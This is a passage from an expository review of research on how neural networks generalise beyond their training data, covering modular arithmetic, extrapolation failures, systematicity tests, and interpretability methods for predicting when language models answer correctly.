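The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. For 1 and 7, which are opposite each other, the midpoint is the centre, which has no direction, so the pizza algorithm cannot find the answer. Zhong and colleagues used a modulus of 59, where no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs are still difficult. Using several circles helps, because numbers that are opposite on one circle may be close together on another. A pizza network was 32.8% accurate when restricted to one circle and 91.4% accurate with three, while a clock network restricted to three circles was 100% accurate.

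Which algorithm a network learned depended on its design. The clock algorithm must multiply values from the two numbers, which ordinary attention can do. The pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which simple units can calculate. In a network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained over 99% of the variation in the output scores for each circle, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

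Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that these are different algorithms. They analysed Zhong and colleagues' published networks and hundreds of their own, treating all the neurons that use the same circle as a group. In both supposed types of network, the inputs to these neurons formed the same disc that results from adding two points on a circle. They conclude that the clock algorithm, as Zhong and colleagues describe it, does not occur naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) goes further and proposes a single abstract algorithm for all networks trained on this task.

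Zhong and colleagues did find a clear difference in behaviour: the pizza network's scores depended much more on the distance between the two numbers. The dispute is partly about whether such a difference means there are two algorithms or two versions of one. The same question arises for the structure account, in which robustness comes from "the right algorithm". Accuracy alone cannot settle the question, because networks of both types can answer every pair correctly.

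### How reliably networks grok

All five networks that Nanda and colleagues trained from different seeds grokked. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, found less consistent results in a transformer with only 11,856 parameters, trained on moduli of up to 10. Ootani counted a run as successful if accuracy on held-out inputs reached 70%. Changing the number of processor threads, which affects only the order in which the computer adds numbers and hence the rounding, reversed the outcome for 49 of 300 seeds. Moving from an ordinary processor to a graphics card reversed it for 19 of 100. The overall success rate did not detectably change in either case, but a conclusion drawn from a single run could easily be wrong.

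The proportion of possible inputs in the training data had a much larger effect. For a × b + c × d with a modulus of 10, none of five runs succeeded with 10% of the inputs, three did with 20%, and all five did with 40%. With a modulus of 7, all three runs succeeded with only 10%. These results fit the account in which varied data produce the right structure, but even the networks that generalised did not arrange the digit embeddings in the clean circle that was expected.

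The fragility may occur only in very small networks or with training sets near the threshold. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), all 20 runs on modular multiplication grokked.

### Multiplication and pictures of letters

Networks trained on modular multiplication appeared to use every possible frequency instead of a few, so the task seemed to require a more complicated algorithm. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) shows that the networks appeared this way because the numbers were listed in their usual order.

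With a modulus of 113, every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3, and its exponent is called its discrete logarithm. For example, 81 is 3⁴, and 17 is 3⁵ because 3⁵ = 243 and 243 − 2 × 113 = 17. Adding the exponents multiplies 81 by 17 and gives 3⁹, which is 21. Direct multiplication gives 1,377, which also leaves a remainder of 21 when divided by 113.

When Nguyen reordered the numbers by their discrete logarithms, four frequencies stood out, and 97% of the neurons in the main layer each responded mostly to one frequency, compared with none in the usual order. The network therefore seems to turn multiplication into addition and then add angles. Nguyen found this pattern in about 80% of seeds, but inferred the mechanism from the weights and activations, without ablations like those of Nanda and colleagues. The result also shows that researchers who find no simple structure may be looking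 for it in the wrong form.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, found a similar algorithm in an image generator. The letters A to W represent the numbers 0 to 22. Given pictures of C and W, the model has to draw a B, because 2 + 22 = 24, which is 1 modulo 23. With one picture per letter, the model learned periodic representations and combined them as the trigonometric identities require. With 256 pictures per letter, it mostly computed the sum in the early steps of drawing and refined the picture later.

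The test again used new pairs of familiar items. Kim and colleagues trained the model on 90% of the pairs and kept both orders of a pair in the same set, so that the model could not learn C + W from W + C. If they had left a letter out of training entirely, the model could have processed its picture, but nothing in the picture would have shown which number the letter stood for.

### Squares beyond the training range

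A network that receives numbers as quantities, rather than as separate symbols, can process a number it has never seen. But its answer may follow a different rule from the one the training data suggest.

Many networks use ReLU units, which output 0 below a threshold and rise in a straight line above it. A network of these units trained on x between 0 and 10 can approximate x² in that range by joining short straight pieces. Beyond 10 there are no training examples to fit, so the last piece usually continues as a straight line. The slope of x² at 10 is 20, so at x = 20 the network outputs roughly 100 + 20 × 10 = 300, although 20² is 400. At x = 100 it outputs about 1,900 instead of 10,000.

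More training points between 0 and 10 make the pieces shorter and the fit closer but do not change this behaviour. *Exactness at Inference* (2026), which argues that only exact mechanisms extrapolate, explains that the outermost pieces extend indefinitely because no data lie beyond them. In networks built from units that level off, the output settles to a constant instead.

In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) tested whether better input features solve the problem. They trained models on sin x between −π and π, on x² between 1 and 2, and on the orbital periods of planets close to their stars. They then tested the models on larger values of x and on planets farther out. The error below is the average error divided by the average size of the correct answer, so a model that always answered 0 would have an error of 100%.

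| Task | Input features | Model | OOD error |
|---|---|---|---|
| sin x | x | Network | 155.9% |
| sin x | sin x and cos x | Network | 0.3% |
| x² | x | Network | 85.1% |
| x² | Logarithm of x | Network | 83.3% |
| x² | Logarithm of x | Linear regression | 3.2% |
| Orbital period | Distance and star's mass | Network | 79.0% |
| Orbital period | Logarithms of both | Network | 60.9% |
| Orbital period | Logarithms of both | Linear regression | 3.8% |

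(The models that used logarithms as inputs also predicted the logarithm of the answer.)

The improvement on sin x is large, but one of the supplied features is the answer. The features also remove the need to extrapolate, because every value of x beyond π has the same sine and cosine as some value in the training range. The coverage account therefore explains this success if coverage refers to the features instead of x.

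Logarithms don't have this effect, since the logarithm of 10 is 2.3, still well beyond the logarithm of 2, which is 0.7. But they turn x² into a straight line, because log x² = 2 log x. Linear regression continues straight lines correctly. The network, with the same features, fitted the training data but did not continue the line. Aguilar and colleagues conclude that the right features are necessary but not sufficient, because the model must also be of a suitable kind and the training data must cover enough of the feature space.

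The training data alone may not show which features are right. Between 1 and 2, x² is close to 4^(x − 1). Both equal 1 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 2, and at x = 1.5 they equal 2.25 and 2. At x = 10, they equal 100 and 262,144. The first function becomes linear if we take logarithms of both x and the answer, whereas the second needs the logarithm of the answer only. A researcher who chooses between these features adds information that the data do not contain.

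A few examples from just beyond the training range can help in choosing features. In 300 trials with sin x, Aguilar and colleagues chose among four sets of features by testing each on such examples, and they picked the sine and cosine every time. When they chose by accuracy on held-out data from inside the range, they picked the sine and cosine 81% of the time.

Features can be useful without describing the process that generated the data. In one experiment, a network had to identify tumours in stained tissue from a hospital that was not in its training data. It scored 0.754, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adjusting the colours with a physical model of how the stains absorb light raised the score to 0.984, and standardising the colours of each image without such a model raised it to 0.987. Correct features can also do harm if some are missing. On a task with four periodic inputs, supplying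 the right features for only some of the inputs led to larger errors than supplying none.

### Repeating a word nine times

A network can also fail to extend a rule as simple as repetition. The clearest recent example comes from a dispute over whether neural networks are systematic. In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human abilities come in connected groups. For example, someone who understands "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John". A system that represents John, Mary and seeing as separate symbols can understand both sentences by rearranging the symbols. They objected that nothing in the design of a neural network guarantees this connection, so a network that happened to have both abilities would not explain why they go together.

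In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported meeting this challenge. They trained a transformer on many small invented languages, in which some words stand for coloured discs and others change the meanings of the words next to them. If "dax" means a red disc, "fep" a blue disc and "dax blicket" three red discs, then "fep blicket" should mean three blue discs. The network receives the examples and the question as one string and answers without changing its weights. Lake and Baroni call the method meta-learning because the network is meant to learn how to learn a new language from examples.

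Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested the best network that Lake and Baroni had released. In its training languages, every transforming word produced between two and eight discs. Goodale and Mascarenhas changed the word for threefold repetition to mean other numbers of repetitions. The network could learn rules for two to eight repetitions, though less reliably for the higher numbers, which had been rarer in training. It could not learn to repeat a disc nine times, or even once, which leaves the disc unchanged. For rules outside this range, it failed even when the examples contained the answer and it only had to copy it.

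The failure with one repetition shows that long outputs were not the only difficulty. When the researchers trained a new network without any rules of length four, it could not reliably learn to repeat something four times, although it had trained on shorter and longer rules. This result is a problem for the version of the coverage account in which training data only have to surround the new inputs. The network seems to have learned each length separately.

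The released network also made mistakes within its range. Goodale and Mascarenhas wrote 100 new questions for the language that Lake and Baroni used in their evaluation, and tried each with every assignment of words to colours. The network answered 51 questions correctly under all assignments and 25 under none. On one question, its accuracy was 62% when the colour to be generalised was green and 16% when it was yellow.

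Lake suggested that the fixed order of the examples might be responsible. Shuffling them raised these figures to 73% and 41%. Accuracy on the whole question rose from 46% to 64%, or from 70% to 86% if one also accepts a second way of grouping the words. The order therefore caused part of the failure, but a systematic learner should not depend on the order of its examples or on which colour is new.

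Another reply is that people also make mistakes, so a network need only be as systematic as people are in practice. Lake and Baroni compared their network with human participants and found similar behaviour. Goodale and Mascarenhas answer that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked what explains systematic behaviour, and that a network cannot settle this question by imitating human answers. They also expect that people who had learned about three and five repetitions would have no trouble with four. They did not test this, but argue that the burden of proof is on those who claim the networks are systematic.

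The network's failure shows that training for systematic generalisation can produce a skill that depends closely on the lengths used in training. The network was trained only on this family of tasks, so the result does not show that large language models cannot repeat a word nine times.

### Counting past forty

A related dispute concerns networks that learn to count. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023), McCoy and Griffiths trained an LSTM on thousands of artificial languages, most of them simple, to give it starting weights that let it learn new languages quickly. They report that it then learned new languages about as well as a Bayesian model, which searches explicitly for simple rules that fit the data. They describe the method as transferring the Bayesian model's preference for simple rules to the network.

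Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, dispute both the comparison and the explanation. One of their tests uses a language in which every string has some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aaabbb. After training on 1,000 strings with at most 16 a's, the network achieved a perfect score by McCoy and Griffiths' measure. But it predicted the end of a string correctly only up to 38 a's, and beyond that it predicted the end too early. The Bayesian model had learned the exact rule, which works for any number.

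The original measure did not detect this failure because it covers only the 25 most common strings. In this language, shorter strings are always more common, so these are the strings with 1 to 25 a's, all within the range where the network counts correctly. Only about one string in five million has more than 38 a's, so a random test sample would probably not reveal the failure either.

The network still counted to more than twice the largest number in its training strings for this language. After training on only ten strings, with at most four a's, it counted correctly to 51. With 100,000 strings and up to 37 a's, it reached only 45. The limit hardly depended on how many strings of this language it was trained on, which suggests that much of its ability to count came from the earlier training on other languages. Goodale and Mascarenhas cite their 2025 work with Yair Lakretz, in which they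 argue that this kind of training can give a network mechanisms such as counters rather than a general preference for simple rules.

Well and colleagues also found that performance on new strings worsened when they trained the network for more than the 6 to 15 passes McCoy and Griffiths had used. They argue that a real preference for simple rules would have prevented this. A defender could reply that stopping early is part of the method, because it keeps the network close to its useful starting weights. Well and colleagues doubt that a fixed number of passes would correctly balance staying close to those weights with fitting the new data.

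They tested one randomly chosen network from the 40 that McCoy and Griffiths had published, and expect the others to behave similarly. They also accept that some tasks may require a network to match the Bayesian model more closely than others. For counting, however, an LSTM can represent the exact rule, so the limit near 40 probably comes from how the network learned rather than from its design.

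## Language models: predicting correct answers from internal variables

Researchers usually know only a few of the values that a language model with billions of parameters computes on the way to its answer, unlike with modular addition. Huang and colleagues asked whether this partial knowledge is enough to predict mistakes after a distribution shift. They predict whether a single model will answer each prompt correctly, whereas Banerjee and colleagues rank whole networks.

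### Swapping a variable between two prompts

One of the model's tasks is to determine whether an item's price lies within a given range. A simple algorithm for this computes two variables. P is true if the price is above the lower bound, and Q is true if it is below the upper bound. The answer is "yes" only if both are true.

A model could give the same answers without computing P or Q. An interchange intervention tests whether it computes them. It copies the activity that seems to encode one variable from the model's run on a source prompt into its run on a base prompt.

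| | Range | Price | P | Q | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5 to 10 dollars | 3 dollars | False | True | No |
| Source | 2 to 6 dollars | 9 dollars | True | False | No |
| Base with P from the source | | | True | True | Yes |

The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on the source prompt and record the activity that seems to encode P.
2. Run the model on the base prompt, pause it at the same layer and word, and put the recorded activity in place of its own.
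3. Let the model finish, and compare its answer with the algorithm's.

The algorithm now gives "yes", although the correct answer to both original prompts is "no". If the model also switches to "yes", the researchers must have copied something like P, because copying the source's answer would have left the base prompt's answer at "no". Copying Q instead makes both variables false, so the answer should stay "no".

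P may be spread over many neurons, so the researchers look for directions in the model's activity instead of single units. If one direction d of length 1 encodes P, the swap is

new activity = b + (d · s − d · b) × d

where b is the base's activity and s the source's. Suppose that b is (5, 0), s is (0, 5) and d is (0.6, 0.8). The base then lies 3 units along d and the source 4, so the swap moves the base by one unit to (5.6, 0.8) and leaves everything at right angles to d unchanged.

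A training procedure called distributed alignment search finds the directions. It uses 10,000 pairs of prompts that the model answered correctly, and adjusts the directions so that the model's answers after a swap match the algorithm's as often as possible. The share of matches is called the interchange intervention accuracy. In the price task, swaps worked best at layers 8 to 10 for P and layers 11 to 12 for Q, both at the whole-number part of the item's price. The model may not compute Q when P is false, since the answer is then always "no".

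### Two ways to predict a correct answer

Counterfactual simulation uses these swaps to judge new answers. Suppose a prompt gives its prices in lira instead of dollars, with a range of 4 to 9 and an item at 6.50, and the model answers "yes". If it followed the algorithm, its activity should encode P as true. A researcher copies that activity into 20 familiar prompts where only P is false, all of which the model had answered correctly. Each answer should change from "no" to "yes". The score is the fraction that do, so 18 changes give 0.9. If only 9 answers change, the score is 0.45, and the model probably reached its "yes" in some other way, so the answer is less trustworthy. The researcher checks Q in the same way.

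Value probing avoids the extra runs. It trains a linear classifier on familiar prompts to predict whether P is true, using only the activity along the directions that encode P. The score is the classifier's confidence on a new prompt. A low score means the activity lies between "true" and "false". Huang and colleagues also expect low scores for activity unlike any in the familiar prompts, but linear classifiers often become more confident far from their decision boundary.

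Counterfactual simulation and value probing were compared with two simpler methods, confidence scores and correctness probes. A confidence score is the probability that the model gives to the words of its answer. A correctness probe is a linear probe trained to separate right answers from wrong ones, usually at the last token of the prompt (a token is a word or part of a word). The correctness probe needs examples of wrong answers, whereas counterfactual simulation and value probing need only correct ones.

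### Five tasks and ten shifts

The main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, on five tasks:

- judging whether a price is within a range;
- completing indirect-object sentences, where two people are at a place, one of them gives something away, and the model has to name the other;
- naming the country of a city;
- answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects;
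- identifying the source of a passage from Harry Potter after an instruction to pretend not to know the books, where the correct response is to withhold the answer.

Each task had two shifts that left the correct procedure unchanged, such as a different currency sign or added typos. The researchers chose shifts that lowered the model's accuracy, by 1 to 27 percentage points. The full training data of such models are usually unavailable, so OOD here means different from the prompts the researchers used to build the predictors. A currency sign that was absent from those prompts, such as the lira sign, may well have been common in the model's own training data.

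They measured each method by its AUC-ROC, a ranking score like the one for the bracket predictors. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose that three correct answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.3. There are six ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one, and the correct answer scores higher in five, so the AUC-ROC is 0.83. A value below 0.5, the level of chance, means that the method tends to prefer wrong answers. (The name refers to the area under a curve that shows how many right and wrong answers a method accepts at each threshold.)

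The table shows one shift from each task. Huang and colleagues tried four versions of the confidence score, and the table gives the best one for each shift.

| Shift | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Last-token probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in another currency | 96% to 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Chinese names in the sentences | 98% to 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
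| City prompts in another language | 90% to 86% | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| A distracting extra option in MMLU | 65% to 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Longer Harry Potter passages | 97% to 96% | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method on 8 of the 10 shifts. Tests on familiar prompts would not have revealed this, because the last-token probe beat it there on three of the five tasks, including the price task (0.96 against 0.91). When the researchers rephrased the indirect-object sentences, the probe's score fell from 0.82 to 0.44, which is about what guessing would give, given a standard deviation of 0.07 across repetitions. The original prompts stopped just before the name, whereas the rephrased ones ended with "Answer:", so the last token may have had a different function.

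A correctness probe that read the causal variable instead of the last token also scored lower on the rephrased sentences, dropping from 0.91 to 0.67, so locating the right variable was not enough by itself. In MMLU and the Harry Potter task, the causal variable is at the last token, so these tasks cannot show that its location matters.

Confidence scores sometimes did as well or better. They were clearly ahead on longer Harry Potter passages and slightly ahead on familiar MMLU questions (0.81 against 0.79). On city prompts in another language and rephrased Harry Potter prompts, the difference was small compared with the variation between repetitions. But the best version of the score changed from case to case, so a developer would have to know in advance which one to trust. On the longer passages, the version using only the words of the answer scored 0.93 and the version using the first words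 of the output scored 0.63. On the rephrased prompts, they scored 0.49 and 0.74 respectively.

Confidence also became worse at predicting correct answers as the model's accuracy fell. In one variant of the city task, each prompt began with two worked examples from the same country. The model's accuracy was 89% when that country was Vietnam and 72% when it was Suriname. Confidence's predictive score was 0.93 for Vietnam and 0.74 for Suriname, while the score for counterfactual simulation stayed between 0.92 and 0.95 for all seven countries tested.

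### What the method needs to know in advance

Counterfactual simulation requires a known algorithm. In the price task, anyone who has that algorithm can get the correct answer by comparing the prices directly, without looking inside the model. The task is a useful test of the idea, but the method is practical only when the researcher knows the structure of a solution without knowing the solution itself.

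Recall is such a case, because knowing that a model looks up a city's country does not reveal the country. Huang and colleagues conclude that confidence scores are better suited to recall tasks, although counterfactual simulation still performed best on both shifts of the city task. For MMLU, the known algorithm covers only how the model selects an option, which is the same for law and algebra, and counterfactual simulation had a small advantage.

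A strong causal effect also does not guarantee good predictions. Higher interchange intervention accuracy generally went with better prediction, but this relation disappeared as the accuracy approached 100%. Some representations in early layers reliably controlled the output but predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these easily whether its final answer is right or wrong. In the city task, for example, a model might correctly represent which city the question is about and then retrieve the wrong country. Swapping the city would reliably change the answer, but would not show whether the model retrieves the right country.

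Llama-3-8B-Instruct dates from 2024 and is far weaker than current models. In a smaller test of Llama-2-13B on familiar city prompts, counterfactual simulation scored 0.88 and confidence scored 0.65. The researchers did not run it on a 70-billion-parameter model because of the computation required.

### Newer models judging their own code

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, applied both methods to Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote programs and then judged whether each one was correct, answering "yes" or "no". These verdicts were often wrong, with accuracies between 57% and 74% when correct and incorrect programs were given equal weight. The researchers located the verdict in six directions of the model's activity and tried to predict when it could be trusted.

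In the first kind of shift, they built the predictors on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested them on another. The table gives average AUC-ROC.

| | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Last-token probe | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
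| Value probing | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The Qwen3-Coder result repeats the earlier finding on a smaller scale. Value probing scored 0.04 higher than the best method that ignored causal roles, a statistically significant difference. For gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly ahead. The advantage for Qwen3-Coder also came mainly from recognising problems on which the model was an unreliable judge. When Campos and colleagues compared verdicts on programs for the same problem, all the trained methods scored about 0.62.

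The predictors transferred much less well to a different type of problem. For Qwen3-Coder's verdicts, every predictor trained on programming contests and tested on practical tasks that use software libraries scored between 0.45 and 0.49, worse than chance. In the other direction, the causal methods scored 0.68 and 0.70, but confidence alone scored 0.67.

On Qwen3-Coder, six random directions predicted correctness in a new language much less well than the six learned ones (0.48 to 0.61, compared with 0.70 to 0.75), so the benefit did not come simply from using few dimensions. In gpt-oss, however, stronger causal control did not bring better prediction. In layers 17 to 21, swaps changed the verdict as intended more than 90% of the time, but the same directions predicted correctness no better than random ones. Prediction was better in layers 11 and 13, where swaps succeeded only 54% to 64% of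 the time. The directions encode the model's verdict, which can be just as definite when it is wrong. Campos and colleagues also cite evidence that a swap can work through a route the model does not normally use.

Their test has an important gap, because gpt-oss normally reasons before it answers, but they made it answer immediately. Reasoning would have taken about 1,100 tokens per program and moved the position where the methods read the activity. The results therefore provide little evidence about models that work through a problem at length.

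### Causal role and invariance

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found in *Causality ≠ Invariance* that even when a variable drives a model's answers, the model may encode it differently if the question is worded differently. They studied prompts that show a relation through examples, such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean → ?", where the answer is "dirty". They tested seven relations, including antonyms, synonyms and plurals, and presented each as open questions in English, as open questions in another language and as multiple choice. The models were two versions each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

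The researchers selected attention heads in two ways. To find heads with a causal effect, they gave the model examples with mismatched word pairs ("house → cold, eagle → small, clean → ?") and replaced one head's output with its average output on prompts with correct examples. If this raises the probability of the correct answer, "dirty", from 2% to 10%, the head's effect is 0.08. The sum of the outputs of the heads with the largest effects is called a function vector. Other researchers had already used function vectors to make models carry out a task.

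To find invariant heads, they compared each head's outputs for every pair of prompts. A head scores well if its outputs for antonym prompts are similar across formats and differ from its outputs for synonym prompts. Adding up the outputs of the highest-scoring heads gives a concept vector.

The two methods selected almost entirely different heads. Their top five heads did not overlap in any of the four models, although both kinds were in similar layers. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from open questions and the other from multiple choice. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation, though they retained some information about the question format.

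Opiełka and colleagues then added the vectors to a model's activity while it read an ambiguous prompt, which contained three antonym pairs, two English-to-French translations, and finally the word "salty". Without intervention, the larger Llama model assigned a probability of 49% to the beginning of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table shows how vectors for "antonym" changed these probabilities, in percentage points.

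| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open questions in French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The fragments "su" and "dou" are probably the beginnings of *sucré* and *doux*. The function vector encoded the format of the prompts as well as the relation. A vector extracted from multiple-choice prompts mainly made the model start an answer such as "(a)".

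Causal role and invariance are separate properties, and a component can have one without the other. Researchers test for a causal role by changing the component and observing the output, and for invariance by changing the input and observing the component. Suppose that component A is active for antonyms in open questions and component B for antonyms in multiple choice, and that each drives the answer in its own format. Both have a causal role, but neither is invariant. Component C is active for antonyms in every format, but later layers do not use it, so it is invariant without having a causal role. In a third format, the model could fail even though C correctly encodes the relation. The structure account therefore needs a variable that both is stable across the shift and controls the answer.

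Unlike C, real concept vectors did change the model's answers. But they hardly worked when the prompt contained no examples of the relation, so they seem to strengthen a task that the prompt has already introduced. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the invariant heads might detect the relation while the causal heads act on it, or that the invariant heads might be part of a backup circuit, but they have not tested either idea.

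To check whether their method had favoured heads tied to one format, they copied activity between formats. This again identified some of the heads behind function vectors and none of those behind concept vectors. However, when they copied activity from open questions into multiple-choice prompts, the largest effect of any head was 0.01 or 0.02, compared with 0.12 to 0.41 for the other combinations. There is therefore only weak evidence that the same heads drive the task in multiple choice as in the other formats.

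These results suggest why counterfactual simulation can work after a shift, and when it might fail. The method copies activity from an unfamiliar prompt into familiar ones, so a swap can succeed only if the variable has a similar encoding in both. The score therefore depends on both the variable's causal role and the stability of its encoding. If a new format changed the encoding as much as it changed the function vectors, swaps might fail even when the model's answer was correct, and the method would wrongly predict an error. The shifts that Huang and colleagues used were mostly milder than a change from open questions to multiple choice.

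### Induction heads and unfamiliar symbols

For copying, there is better evidence that a causal mechanism matters most on unfamiliar inputs. Given a sequence such as "A B C … A B", a model should predict C. Two attention heads can do this together. A previous-token head in an earlier layer marks each position with the token before it, so the position of C carries the mark "B". An induction head in a later layer attends to the position whose mark matches the current token, B, and copies the token at that position, C. This works for any tokens, even ones that have never appeared together.

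Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, trained small transformers on sequences of 64 tokens in which a segment of 10 to 19 tokens appeared twice and some tokens were much more common than others. The OOD test used segments of 25 tokens and made all tokens equally common. A one-layer transformer learned only which tokens were common. A two-layer transformer did the same at first, but after about 2,000 training steps it suddenly began to copy correctly on both ID and OOD sequences. At the same point, the directions the first layer writes to came to match the directions the second layer reads from.

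Whether the network learned to copy OOD depended on the variety of its training data. When the repeated segments came from a pool of fewer than 740, it did not learn to do so within 20,000 steps, and with a small pool it memorised the segments instead. With pools between 750 and 1,000, more variety made it learn the rule sooner. This clearly fits the account in which varied data improve OOD generalisation by producing the right internal structure.

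Song and colleagues then disabled 50 induction heads in each of several pretrained language models with roughly 7 to 11 billion parameters. In one task, the models saw examples such as "tennis is sport" and had to give the category of a new word. In the OOD version, arbitrary symbols replaced the categories, such as "@%" for sport. Disabling the heads hardly affected accuracy on the ordinary prompts but greatly reduced it on the symbol prompts, and disabling 50 random heads did much less damage. The same happened with indirect-object sentences when symbols replaced the names.

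The damage was thus greater after the shift, as expected if induction heads support robustness, but the task partly guarantees this result. A model can learn in training that tennis is a sport, but "@%" is defined only in the prompt, so the model needs some way to retrieve symbols from there. The experiment shows that induction heads perform this retrieval, but not that they help with every unfamiliar input.

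The pattern was less consistent in school mathematics problems, where the unfamiliar version had symbols for names and objects and new numbers.

| Induction heads disabled in Llama-3-70B | Ordinary problems | Problems with symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 96% |
| 100 | 92% | 95% |
| 150 | 86% | 61% |
| 200 | 60% | 40% |
| 250 | 51% | 51% |

Disabling 150 heads mostly reduced accuracy on the unfamiliar problems, but disabling 250 severely reduced it on both familiar and unfamiliar problems. Disabling 250 random heads instead left accuracies of 87% and 94%. Song and colleagues suggest that the written solutions depend on copying earlier results into later steps, which would make induction heads important for familiar problems too.

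In experiments, many previous-token and induction heads shared a small set of directions, called a bridge. In a copying test, removing these directions from the attention calculation sharply reduced accuracy, while keeping only these directions reduced it slightly. The heads can therefore pass information through shared directions instead of each pair needing its own.

### Extra features as a sign of unfamiliar input

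A sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds a model's activity from a small number of learned features, can help detect inputs unlike the training data even when no algorithm for the task is known. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer and a set of sparse autoencoders on simple stories without typos. When they added a typo to every word of new stories, the number of active features in the sixth layer rose by nearly 30%.

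Typos also reduce the accuracy of larger models. When 5% of the words contained typos, accuracy on MMLU fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano, a model that reasons before answering. In Llama, the number of active features rose as accuracy fell. The researchers had no access to the internal activity of GPT-5-thinking-nano.

They combine two signs of unfamiliar input into an energy score:

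energy = (reconstruction error) / (typical error) + Σ zᵢ × ln((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

zᵢ is how strongly feature i is active, and pᵢ is the share of training inputs that activate it. A feature that is active on 1% of training inputs adds 9.2 to the score when its strength is 2, while one that is active on half of them adds nothing. The score is therefore high when rare features are active or when the autoencoder rebuilds the activity poorly. With typos in half the words, the average score rose from 528 to 569.

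The score measures unfamiliarity rather than error, and a model may answer an unusual prompt correctly or a familiar one wrongly. Suresh and colleagues did not test how well the score ranks correct answers above wrong ones, so it cannot be compared directly with counterfactual simulation. The autoencoder was also trained only on clean text, so some of the extra features may appear because it handles typos poorly, not because the model processes them differently.

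The researchers also tried to reduce the unusual activity by fine-tuning Llama so that its features on faulty speech transcripts moved closer to their average on clean versions of the same passages. Accuracy at answering questions about the transcripts rose from 49.5% to 58.3%. But accuracy on the clean passages also rose, from 60.0% to 67.9%, so the gap narrowed by only about one percentage point and most of the improvement was not specific to the shift. A comparison with ordinary fine-tuning on the same passages would show how much of the improvement depends on the features.

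## When it is justified to say a model has learned a general rule

A general rule is a mapping that gives the right answer across a stated domain, including parts absent from training. A model may answer unfamiliar prompts correctly without having learned such a rule. The structure account ties general rules to the network's internal mechanism. It combines two easily confused but logically independent claims, that the right mechanism guarantees robustness and that robustness requires the right mechanism.

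### Whether the right mechanism guarantees robustness

Several networks in the earlier experiments could fail despite having all or most of the right mechanism. The modular-addition network could add angles, but it would have had no angle for a number missing from its training data. Networks trained with many wrong labels contained nearly correct angles, yet answered fewer than 1% of questions correctly. In language models, some attention heads encoded a relation in the same way in every format, but other heads drove the answers.

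The mechanism must therefore receive usable inputs and control the output. With these conditions added, the claim is true but almost trivial, because a network will be right if it applies the correct procedure to correct inputs and returns the result.

The training data must also be sufficient to determine the mechanism. *Exactness at Inference* describes a zigzag line with fifty teeth. A ReLU network can represent the whole line exactly, but one trained on only three teeth will not reproduce the other 47. The same kind of network can learn |x| from a short interval around zero and extend it beyond that interval with almost no error, because the function has only one corner and the data include it.

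### Whether robustness requires the right mechanism

Some networks have passed OOD tests without the right mechanism. A network that ignores the leading digits of long numbers still adds them correctly modulo 100. CLIP recognised sketches largely because its training data contained sketches. A network that received sin x as an input had little to compute in order to output it. A network whose output levels off outside the training range may stay close to the correct answers by luck if they level off too.

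A defender of the claim can reply that each of these networks would fail under some other shift. For example, a network that ignores leading digits would fail modulo 113. On this view, only the right mechanism would work under every shift. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a precise version of this idea.

### What an agent must know to survive every shift

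In their theorem, an agent is anything that chooses a decision based on what it observes, so an image classifier counts. The environment is a set of variables, and a causal model specifies which variables directly affect which others and how likely each value of a variable is given its direct causes. A shift is an intervention that either fixes a variable's value or transforms it in the same way everywhere, such as by moving every object to the left. Interventions can also be mixed, so that each occurs with some probability. Regret is the difference between the best possible average score and the agent's average score.

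Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent has zero regret under every mixture of such interventions, its decisions determine the entire causal model of the variables that influence its score. If its regret is small but not zero, its decisions determine an approximate model. The error grows in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be missing.

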